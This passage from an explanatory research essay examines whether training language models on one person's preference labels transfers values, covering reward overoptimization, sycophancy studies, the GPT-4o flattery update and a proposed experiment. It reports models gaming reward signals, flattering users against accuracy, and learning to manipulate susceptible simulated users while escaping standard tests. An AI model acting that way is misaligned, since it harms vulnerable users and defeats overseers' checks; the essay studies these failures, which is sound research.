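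None of these experiments used one person's preferences, so conclusions about single-annotator training can only be inferred from them. But if the same labels can produce wide or narrow changes depending on the training method, the breadth of the change is weak evidence of how broadly the person holds the value. A taste may also spread to more subjects than a value does. If a modest tone spreads as easily as flattery, a model could sound like its annotator on every subject without sharing any of the annotator's values.

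### Telling a value from a stereotype

Suppose 100 people all prefer hedged medical answers, and 70 of them also prefer answers that support strict rules for approving drugs. A model trained on any one person's medical labels might infer that the two preferences usually go together and predict support for strict rules every time. It would be right for 70% of the people, compared with 50% from guessing, even though none of them had rated answers on that subject. That would look like value transfer, but the model would be wrong about the other 30 people.

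The right baseline is therefore a model that predicts what is typical of similar people, which would also score 70% here. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the 30 exceptions, since these are the cases a stereotype gets wrong. In a related comparison by Peng and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 1, the full twins' answers differed by an average of 0.132 from those of demographic twins and 0.252 from those of the real people. The full twins were much closer to a demographic profile than to the real people, even though they had hundreds of those people's other answers.

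A more direct test would use pairs of people who belong to the same type but disagree about drug rules. The researcher would train one model on each person's medical labels, then try to match each model to its person from its predictions about drug rules. Since both people share a type, models that had learned only the type would be matched correctly half the time. A higher rate over many pairs would show that the medical labels carried information about the individual's views on that subject, beyond their type.

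The researcher could also change some of the labels and retrain the model. Suppose the person's medical labels favor both honesty about uncertainty and formal English. If reversing only the formality labels changes the model's predictions about drug rules, those predictions depended partly on what the model associates with people who like formal English. If the model learned to value honesty about uncertainty, reversing the honesty labels should change its choices between candid and overconfident tax advice, but reversing the formality labels should not.

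A model may be unable to pass these tests for some values. If two people give identical medical labels but disagree about drug rules, the same training procedure will produce the same model for both, and it can't be right about both people's views on drug rules. The best it could do would be to predict the typical view. The developer would have to ask each person about drug rules to learn which view they hold.

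## What happens when a model is optimized to please one judge?

A reward model can rank most pairs of responses correctly and still be a bad guide for training. Some responses score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them, and RLHF makes those responses more likely too. Past a certain point, more training raises the scores but makes the responses worse, which researchers call overoptimization.

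When one person supplies all the labels, a bad response can score highly because the reward model mispredicted that person's choice, or because the person didn't notice what was wrong with it. More labels from the same person can correct the mispredictions, but not the oversights.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates overoptimization with three possible answers to one prompt. The starting model writes a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a bad one 2%. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The bad answer scores highest because the reward model partly rewards an irrelevant feature of it. The reward model would still score the better answer higher in 92% of random pairs of different answers, since few pairs would include the bad one. The table applies the earlier formula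 for the best trade-off between reward and penalty, where a smaller β means stronger optimization.

| Penalty weight β | Bad answers written | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Optimization helps at first, because the model gives good answers instead of mediocre ones. Then it starts to give mostly the overrated bad answer, and the true value of its output falls below where it started while the score keeps rising.

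Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the person's part, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of many responses, the true score followed

gain = d·(a − b·d),

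where d is the square root of a standard measure of distance from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for drifting from the starting model did no more good than stopping early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods overoptimize too. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and correcting for length didn't solve the problem.

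### How much optimization can one person's labels support?

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Newer ones can learn from fewer, as Dong and colleagues' individual models did with 1,000 labels from simulated users.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much M comparisons can improve a model:

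gain ≤ σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

σ is how much the quality of responses varies, K is how far the model may drift from its starting point, and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a given prompt. Because M appears inside a logarithm, extra labels soon add little to the limit. If p is 100% and K is large, the limit with 6,500 comparisons from one busy Anthropic crowdworker is 86% of the limit with all 162,000 comparisons in the dataset. If p is 1%, it is 78%.

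By this measure, one diligent annotator could support most of the improvement that a crowd could, though the formula gives only an upper limit. It also implies that the drift a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so a model trained on a small dataset should be optimized less. In tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, the results closely matched the predicted logarithmic growth. These tests again used a large reward model in place of the person, so they don't cover errors that a human would miss.

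A person can correct some overrated responses by judging new output as training continues, as the rater in the backflip experiment did, but only if they can tell that something is wrong. It is easy to hear a tune collapse into repeated notes, as Branwen's did, but an annotator may not notice a false statement about a drug.

### An error that costs nothing

Suppose two medical answers are equally good except that one contains a false statement. Annotators who notice it always reject that answer. Those who miss it choose at random, unless the statement makes the answer more appealing, for example by sounding reassuring. The table compares a single annotator who always misses the error with a pool in which 30% of annotators notice it. It assumes the starting model writes the false answer 5% of the time and β is 0.1.

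| Extra appeal to people who miss the error | Effect on score, one annotator | False answers written | Effect on score, pool | False answers written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% | −0.62 | 0.01% |
| 0.5 points | +0.50 | 89% | −0.26 | 0.4% |
| 1.5 points | +1.50 | over 99.99% | +0.29 | 49% |

If the error has no extra appeal, the single annotator doesn't penalize it, so training leaves it as common as before. If it has modest extra appeal, training for that annotator makes it dominate. The pool penalizes the error in both cases, even though most of its members miss it. But once the extra appeal exceeds about 0.92 points, the members who miss the error outweigh those who catch it, and the pool rewards it too.

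A single annotator can be better than this pool. If the developer picked one member at random, there would be a 30% chance of getting someone who always rejects the error, and that person's labels would penalize it more than the pool's do.

### Blind spots that a pool shares

If nobody in the pool catches the error, adding people doesn't help. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyze this for language models that act as judges, but the mathematics also applies to people whose scores a developer averages. If J judges make errors with variance σ² and average correlation ρ, their mean score has an error variance of

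σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J).

With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred judges are worth only 4.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than five.

The judges' scores can't reveal errors the judges share, just as they can't reveal shared tastes. Afrin and Shihab prove that detecting such errors takes outside evidence or further assumptions, so agreement among annotators isn't proof that they are right.

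In experiments, using several reward models or model judges has helped but has not solved the problem. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that combining reward models reduced overoptimization, especially when the models had been pretrained separately. Some failures remained because all the models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training on math problems went more smoothly with several judges than with one, but both setups ended in collapse, with rewards rising as accuracy fell.

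### Rewarding agreement

People may also share a preference for answers that agree with them. A model is sycophantic if it seeks approval at the expense of accuracy or good advice, for instance by endorsing a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) searched Anthropic's preference data for the origins of this behavior. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the annotators' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response annotators preferred, although they also tended to favor truthful responses. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

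Agreement isn't sycophantic when the user is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model also judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But for moral and interpersonal claims that the model considered invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while in Community Alignment the less agreeable response was preferred more often, by 2.3 points.

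Whether human feedback favors flattery therefore depends on who is judging, what they see and what instructions they have, so a single annotator could push a model strongly toward agreement or away from it.

An annotator who labels answers to their own questions will find sycophancy especially hard to notice, because sycophantic answers agree with what they already believe. In a pool of annotators, other people can judge those answers. The labels also don't show whether the model should agree with whoever is asking or repeat this annotator's opinions. A developer could find out which the model learned by testing it with a user who holds the opposite view.

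For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful responses. The models learned to recognize these susceptible users and treat them differently, even when they made up only 2% of users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change.

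The simulated users were deliberately easy to exploit, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen with real people. It does show that good average behavior can hide harm to a few users. When a model is trained on one annotator, no majority can hide the harm, but if that annotator is susceptible, no one else's ratings discourage the harmful behavior.

### Does knowing the user make a model more sycophantic?

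A model can also adapt to one person without further training, by reading about them. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 students, who asked an average of 90 questions each. They then asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts whose writers had behaved badly, according to the Reddit community. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

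Each model answered with no information about the student, with the student's conversations, or with a memory profile summarizing those conversations. The changes below are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
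| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which may explain much of their effect. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations unrelated to the student, with increases of 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages written for synthetic users. Putting the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference, so the effect came from information that fitted the user. The increase shrank to between 2.4 and 3.5 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

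How a system stores its memories may also affect sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems with plain chat histories and found more sycophancy with the memory systems. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from past conversations.

All three studies gave models information about a user but didn't train them on that user's preference pairs. The studies show that personal information can lead models to agree with a user when they shouldn't, and that some models do this much less than others, but they don't measure the effect of training on one person's choices.

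### The GPT-4o update

Feedback from a very large group can also make a model sycophantic. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter ChatGPT users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the company trusted the positive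 results.

This resembles the last row of the table on false answers, where the appeal of an error outweighs the objections of those who notice it. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's further explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." A person may enjoy a flattering answer today and regret following it next month, but an immediate rating records only the enjoyment.

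### More judges, better information and fixed rules

A second annotator can catch factual errors that the first one misses, but only if the developer combines their judgments sensibly. Suppose five annotators each notice 30% of errors, independently. At least one of them will notice 83% of the errors, but a majority will notice only 16%, fewer than a single annotator would. For factual matters, letting any annotator flag an error and then checking the flag works better than taking a vote. The check is necessary because false alarms also add up. If each annotator wrongly flags 5% of correct answers, again independently, at least one of the five will flag 23% of them.

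Extra annotators also need to know something the first one doesn't. Sharma and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose between a convincing answer that endorsed a misconception and an answer that corrected it. Five people judged each pair, and they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize.

A better-informed judge can select sycophantic responses much less often. For each misconception, Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 responses with a model they had told to be sycophantic, then used different judges to pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the preference model behind Claude 2 picked a sycophantic response about 75% of the time. An idealized judge that always preferred the truth did so about 25% of the time, presumably in part because some sets contained no truthful response. Sycophancy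 also fell, though by much less, when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the preference model read.

The evidence for delayed judgments is more indirect. An annotator could rate advice again after acting on it, which would address the short-term feedback that OpenAI blamed. But people also change their answers without learning anything new, as participants in the memory study did. A developer would therefore need the annotator to judge some pairs again without knowing how the advice turned out, as a comparison.

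Fixed rules can protect against errors that the annotator never notices. *One Adapts to Any* suggests combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters responses, which might also offset the losses in safety accuracy that Dong and colleagues measured. Filtering is stricter than subtracting points. If a rule subtracts 2 points from a false answer but the annotator's preference adds 3, the answer still gains a point, whereas a filter would remove it regardless of its score. However, a filter stops only what it can detect. Williams and colleagues tried filtering out problematic conversations and mixing safety data into training, but both methods only partly worked, and filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

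The rules themselves can also reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values they had chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness. The instructions for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, they trained one small model on instructions that emphasized it and another on instructions that favored its opposite. Emphasizing the value produced more inappropriate agreement in all 20 cases, by an average of three percentage points.

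### Who should set the limits?

In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue that users should be able to adapt a model to themselves, but only within limits that other people set. Personalization could give users more control and serve people whose values differ from those of the few crowdworkers who usually supply the labels. But it could also reinforce users' biases, make them dependent on the model and divide society into groups that rarely encounter opposing views. Kirk and colleagues don't assume that a model adapted to someone's preferences will act in ways the person would endorse on reflection.

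Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control. The law rules out severely harmful content, such as incitement to genocide, for every user. Within the law, each provider sets its own limits, and users decide the rest, such as the reading level and style of the answers. A lower level can't override a higher one. They leave open exactly where the limits should go, because that is a choice about how to balance individual freedom against harm to others.

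Under this scheme, an annotator could insist on three-sentence medical answers, but the provider could still forbid false claims in them. Preventing sycophancy would mostly be the provider's responsibility, since flattery is rarely illegal and the person being flattered may not object. But Kirk and colleagues note that a provider's profit motives can shape its limits, and that providers could exploit users' dependence much as social media companies do. A company that earns more when people keep chatting may have little reason to limit flattery strictly.

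## Is one-person training a good testbed for studying value transfer?

A testbed is a simplified setting where researchers can study a problem before facing it in full. To study value transfer, they could train a model on one person's labels and check whether it acts on what that person cares about, without having to reconcile that person's preferences with anyone else's. Theorists of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, made the same simplification before anyone trained chatbots this way.

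### Theories that begin with one human

The approval-directed agent, proposed in 2014, has a single human overseer. Before acting, the agent estimates how highly the overseer would rate each option after considering it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating. RLHF with one annotator works similarly, except that the reward model predicts the annotator's quick judgments. With both methods, an action gets no credit for merits the human can't see, and too much credit if the human mistakes it for something better.

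Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between one human and one robot. Both receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has to work it out from what the human does.

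In their example, each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human working alone would make two paperclips. If the human does this and the robot assumes that the human is acting as if alone, the robot learns only that θ is above 0.5 and makes 90 more paperclips, for a total reward of 47.8. If the human instead gives up a little reward to teach the robot, by making one of each, the robot infers that the human is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51.

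Annotators who know they are training a model might pick the answer that teaches the lesson they have in mind over the one they prefer. A researcher who wants to study a person's own preferences should therefore ask that person not to pick answers in order to teach the model.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention several humans with competing objectives only as a possible extension. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, discuss why research has concentrated on what they call single/single delegation, in which one human, or an institution united enough to count as one, hands a task to one AI system. This case is conceptually simpler, and getting an AI system to do what even one person wants is still hard. They call it the "first and simplest prerequisite" for safely bringing highly intelligent AI into society, because anyone who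 can't solve it is unlikely to solve the more complicated cases.

But Critch and Krueger also warn that studying only this case can be misleading, because it is unlikely to last. Once a powerful system works well for one person, other people will want a share of the control, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and competitors will try to build their own. Many people would then be using many systems, which could interact in ways nobody planned. Critch and Krueger cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden stock-market fall that they attribute to competing firms' trading algorithms.

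### What one person offers a researcher

When a model trained on a single annotator's preferences acts against that person's values, a researcher can rule out badly combined preferences from different people as the cause. The researcher can also ask the annotator some questions more than once to estimate how accurately a perfect model of that person could predict their answers.

Another advantage is that the researcher can trace differences between models to particular labels. Suppose two people label the same 3,000 pairs and disagree on 30% of them. A researcher who trains a model on each person's labels, with otherwise identical settings, knows that any consistent difference between the models comes from those 900 labels. Some of the 900 are noise, though. If each person changes their answer on 20% of repeated pairs, one person labeling everything twice would produce two datasets that differ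 in 600 labels, so only about 300 of the 900 reflect lasting disagreement. A trait both models share is harder to trace, because it could come from pretraining or from a preference both people hold.

The researcher can also go back to the person and ask new questions. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses for the PRISM dataset two years earlier. Each participant saw the description they had written in 2023 of how an AI should behave. While 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, almost half edited it when they had the chance.

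Each participant then talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second and third were copies of it tuned on PRISM ratings, one with standard DPO on everyone's pooled ratings and the other with Li and colleagues' method, which learns a few extra vectors for each user. The fourth was a generic model with a description of the participant in its prompt. The last two columns compare each model with the first.

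| Model | Favorite first response | Rating out of 100 | Price participants would pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Generic, with a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Participants clearly preferred both tuned models to the generic one, including in conversations about emotional wellbeing, which the original study did not cover. The personalized model did only slightly better than the pooled one. Among participants who picked one of these two as their favorite, about 53% picked the personalized model, a borderline significant difference.

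The pooled data also included the participant's own ratings, so this comparison measures only the benefit of recording who gave each rating. The average PRISM participant had supplied about 46 ratings, and the personalized model still learned mostly from other people, so *PRISM-X* can't show what thousands of labels from one person would do on their own. But it shows that researchers can bring annotators back years later for a blind test, and it gives a baseline that a one-person model should beat.

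### What could make the results misleading?

A study of one person can show that value transfer is possible, but not how common it is. If that person passes a test of value transfer, the true success rate among similar people could still be as low as 5%. If 20 out of 20 people pass, a rate below about 86% becomes implausible. More labels from the same person wouldn't narrow this uncertainty. Researchers can reduce it by repeating the whole experiment with more people, so it isn't a reason to abandon one-person training.

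However, recruiting more people doesn't separate values from habits. In *PRISM-X*, every extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being the participant's favorite by 1.57, and tuning made responses longer. The personalized model still beat the generic one on all three of the study's main measures after adjustment for length, while the pooled model lost more of its lead. But the remaining advantage may not reflect a match in values, because tuning also made the models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend, and participants rated responses with these traits higher even at equal length.

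The best reply is that crowd data also mixes values with habits, and that one person can label new pairs designed to separate them, as in the medical example. This is a good answer for any value the researcher thinks to test, but it doesn't help with a habit nobody has noticed, so this objection seems the most serious.

People may also be poor judges of models trained on their own choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that personalizes a model by blending several specialized ones according to a user's choices. To try it on a human, one of the researchers chose between image captions twice, first as if for a children's picture book and then as if editing a photography magazine. The same researcher then compared the two resulting models on new images without knowing which was which. The researcher preferred the picture-book model 89 to 5, with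 6 ties, when judging for the picture book, and the magazine model 93 to 3, with 4 ties, when judging for the magazine.

Shen and colleagues present this only as a demonstration that the method can work, since the rater knew the hypothesis and was following instructions. Hiding the models' names probably didn't help much, because the rater could tell which model wrote a caption by whether it was plain or ornate.

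Ordinary participants can be biased too. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) suggests that people who help build an AI agent to represent their preferences may come to trust it too much. When Kirk and colleagues asked participants which first response felt most personalized, participants chose the one they liked best 79% of the time. They were least likely to choose the response from the model whose prompt described them. A person's feeling that a model is personalized to them is therefore weak evidence that it is.

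This problem is the easiest to fix. Researchers can recruit people who don't know the hypothesis and include a model trained on a stranger's labels. They can also test whether the model predicts choices that the person made before trying it. The result of that test doesn't depend on how the person feels about the model.

The last objection is that one-person training can't show what to do when people disagree, or whose values a widely used model should follow. Critch and Krueger partly answer this by separating the benefits of research from those of deployment. Research on one person should help researchers understand these harder cases, but releasing systems designed for one person could cause harm if nobody has studied how those systems interact.

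The objection therefore limits what researchers can conclude from the testbed, but doesn't make it useless. A set of one-person models could even help researchers study conflict. With 20 such models, they could try different rules for combining the models' choices and ask the 20 people what they thought of the results.

### Can a program stand in for the person?

Labels from real people are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use simulated users. For *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) created 1,586 fictional Americans from census survey records, adding personality scores and details written by GPT-4. They collected 200 preference pairs for each persona. For each pair, GPT-4 answered a question without information about the persona, then rewrote its answer to suit them. The dataset records the rewritten answer as preferred. When GPT-4 played the persona and compared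 the two answers, it chose the rewritten one 96% of the time.

GPT-4 wrote both answers and checked the labels. Castricato and colleagues brought in 80 people, but asked each of them to imitate one of 20 personas. Agreement between GPT-4's choices and theirs was mostly 0.6 to 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that people and GPT-4 make similar predictions about how a fictional character would choose, but not whether GPT-4 would choose as a real person does.

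Kirk and colleagues tested that directly by having GPT-4o play each of their participants, using the participant's demographics and self-descriptions. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them. The middle column below shows the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last row compares the participant's ranking with one the researchers worked out from that participant's ratings.

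| Source of the ranking | Agreement with the participant's ranking | Same favorite |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32% |
| GPT-4o, after reading the participant's | 0.22 | 40% |
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 69% |

The simulations were much better at predicting the average. Their overall scores for the four models correlated with human scores at 0.98 or 0.99, though a high correlation is fairly easy to get with only four models. The version that read the real conversations wrongly ranked the pooled model above the personalized one, and this is the comparison that matters most for this testbed.

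Simulated users also differed from people in some of their habits. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o preferred the model listed first 45% of the time and the one listed last 7% of the time, although the order was random. For humans, the figures were 24% and 29%. Simulated users were more like one another and more sycophantic than real ones. In human conversations, a more sycophantic message from the user tended to make the model's next reply more sycophantic, but in simulated conversations it tended to make the reply less so. A study of how sycophancy develops with simulated users could therefore find the opposite of what happens with people.

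GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues note that better simulation methods exist, but newer models have had similar trouble. *PrivacySIM* (2026) gave recent language models a user's demographics, experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, and found that they imitated the user's privacy decisions only modestly well. The extra information about attitudes and experience barely helped with the users who were hardest to simulate.

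*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* suggests that agreement between simulated judges isn't a good check either. Three people and five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, decided which facts about a user should affect the answer to a question. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement was 0.60 among the models, 0.43 among the people, and only 0.30 between the models and the people. The models marked 40% to 60% of the facts as relevant, while the people marked about 20%. People also judged 54.6% of the personalized answers to be no better than generic ones, and every model rated the personalized answers higher than people did.

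That study's reward models correlated only weakly with human ratings (about 0.3), and the choice of judges may be part of the reason. The annotators were rating answers written for somebody else, and their ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. In one-person training, each person can rate answers meant for them.

Simulated users can also be very consistent without having stable preferences. Shen and colleagues used language models to play readers with different needs. Two of these readers judged summaries of radiology reports. One was a ward doctor who wanted nothing important left out, and the other was an emergency doctor who wanted the urgent conclusion first, in as few words as possible. When the researchers repeated the judgments, these two readers made the same choice at least 99.6% of the time, excluding ties and cases where the choice depended on the order of the answers.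 By comparison, people in the memory study repeated 68% of their choices.

Rewording the description of a simulated reader could change the result. In all six pairs tested, the simulated reader initially preferred the model fitted to its own choices over the one fitted to a contrasting reader's. After the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, this held for every pair except the ward doctor's. With the reworded description, the share of judgments that depended on the order of the two summaries rose from 49.4% to 73.4%, and the ward doctor's own model won only 34.5% of the 119 comparisons that still had a clear winner. Repeating the test with the same description would have missed this problem.

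Simulated users are still useful when researchers need to know the right answer in advance. Shen and colleagues also built simulated readers that scored stories by fixed weights on qualities such as imagery and surprise. When they gradually moved the weights from a literary taste to a commercial one, the personalized models' stories generally changed to match. Tests like this can show whether a training method works on simulated readers, but not whether it works on a person, whose values nobody has written down as a list of weights.

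### An experiment that would be informative

A good experiment would compare models trained on several real people, and use programmed annotators only to check that its tests work. It could go like this:

1. Recruit 20 people who have no part in the research. Ask them to choose the answers they personally prefer, without trying to teach the model.
2. Have everyone label the same 3,000 pairs on a few subjects, such as money, health and work. Each person later labels 300 of the pairs again.
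3. Train a separate model on each person's 3,000 labels. As a control for each person, train another model on the same pairs, taking each label from a randomly chosen member of the other 19. Train every model at least twice with different random settings.
4. Choose two subjects that were not in the training data, and write pairs for which values and tastes point to different answers. Each person labels these pairs twice, before trying any of the models.
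5. Have each person compare answers from their own model with answers from the pooled model and from a stranger's model, without knowing which is which. Other participants then judge the same answers.

All the models should start from the same language model, preferably one without preference training, since otherwise they would all begin with a crowd's preferences. The labeling in step 2 would take each person 55 hours at one pair a minute. Labels from 20 people would cost about £13,000 at the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid.

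The main result would be how well each model predicts its own annotator's choices on the new subjects. A useful measure is

share of the possible gain = (own model − pooled model) / (ceiling − pooled model),

where each term is a percentage of correct predictions and the ceiling comes from the repeated labels. If the ceiling is 85% and the pooled model scores 65%, an own model that scores 75% has achieved half of the possible gain, while one that scores 66% has achieved only 5%. The researchers should also check the stranger's model. If it scores 75% too, the gain probably comes from having one consistent annotator, and not from this person's values.

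The blind ratings need a similar check. Suppose people prefer their own model's answers to the pooled model's 60% of the time. If other participants compare the same answers and prefer the personal model's only half the time, that model has learned something particular to its annotator. If they also prefer that model's answers 60% of the time, it may write better answers in general.

With 150 blind comparisons per person, the experiment could reliably detect an average win rate of about 54%, assuming the true rate varies between people by about five percentage points. It could miss an advantage as small as the one in *PRISM-X*. But if thousands of labels from one person produced a benefit that small, one-person training would be an inefficient way to study value transfer.

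Adding two programmed annotators would test whether the experiment can distinguish values from tastes. One always picks the answer that is more honest about the evidence, and the other always picks the answer with fewer list items. Both label the same training pairs that the people label, and a separate model is trained on each one's choices. The tests on new subjects should show that the first model learned a value and the second only a taste. If they don't, failing to find value transfer from real people would be very weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

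A testbed can be good even if the answer is disappointing, so evidence against value transfer isn't always evidence against the testbed:

| Result on the new subjects | What it would mean | For or against the testbed? |
|---|---|---|
| People's own models beat the pooled and strangers' models where values and tastes conflict, and mainly their own annotators prefer the answers | Values transferred | Strongly for |
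| People's own models do better only on matters of style | Tastes transferred, but the tests found no transfer of values | For, because it told the two apart |
| People's own models do no better, although people disagree consistently and the programmed value was detected | This many labels didn't transfer individual values | For, though the answer is negative |
| People contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other | There is little individual preference to detect | Against, at least for these subjects |
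| The tests miss the programmed value, or retraining changes a model as much as switching annotators does | The experiment can't measure value transfer | Against |

The researchers should decide before training how large a gain would count as success, and keep the answers to the new pairs away from whoever chooses the training settings. Otherwise they could keep adjusting the settings until a person's model passed, and the result would show how well the settings fit the test instead of whether the person's values had transferred.
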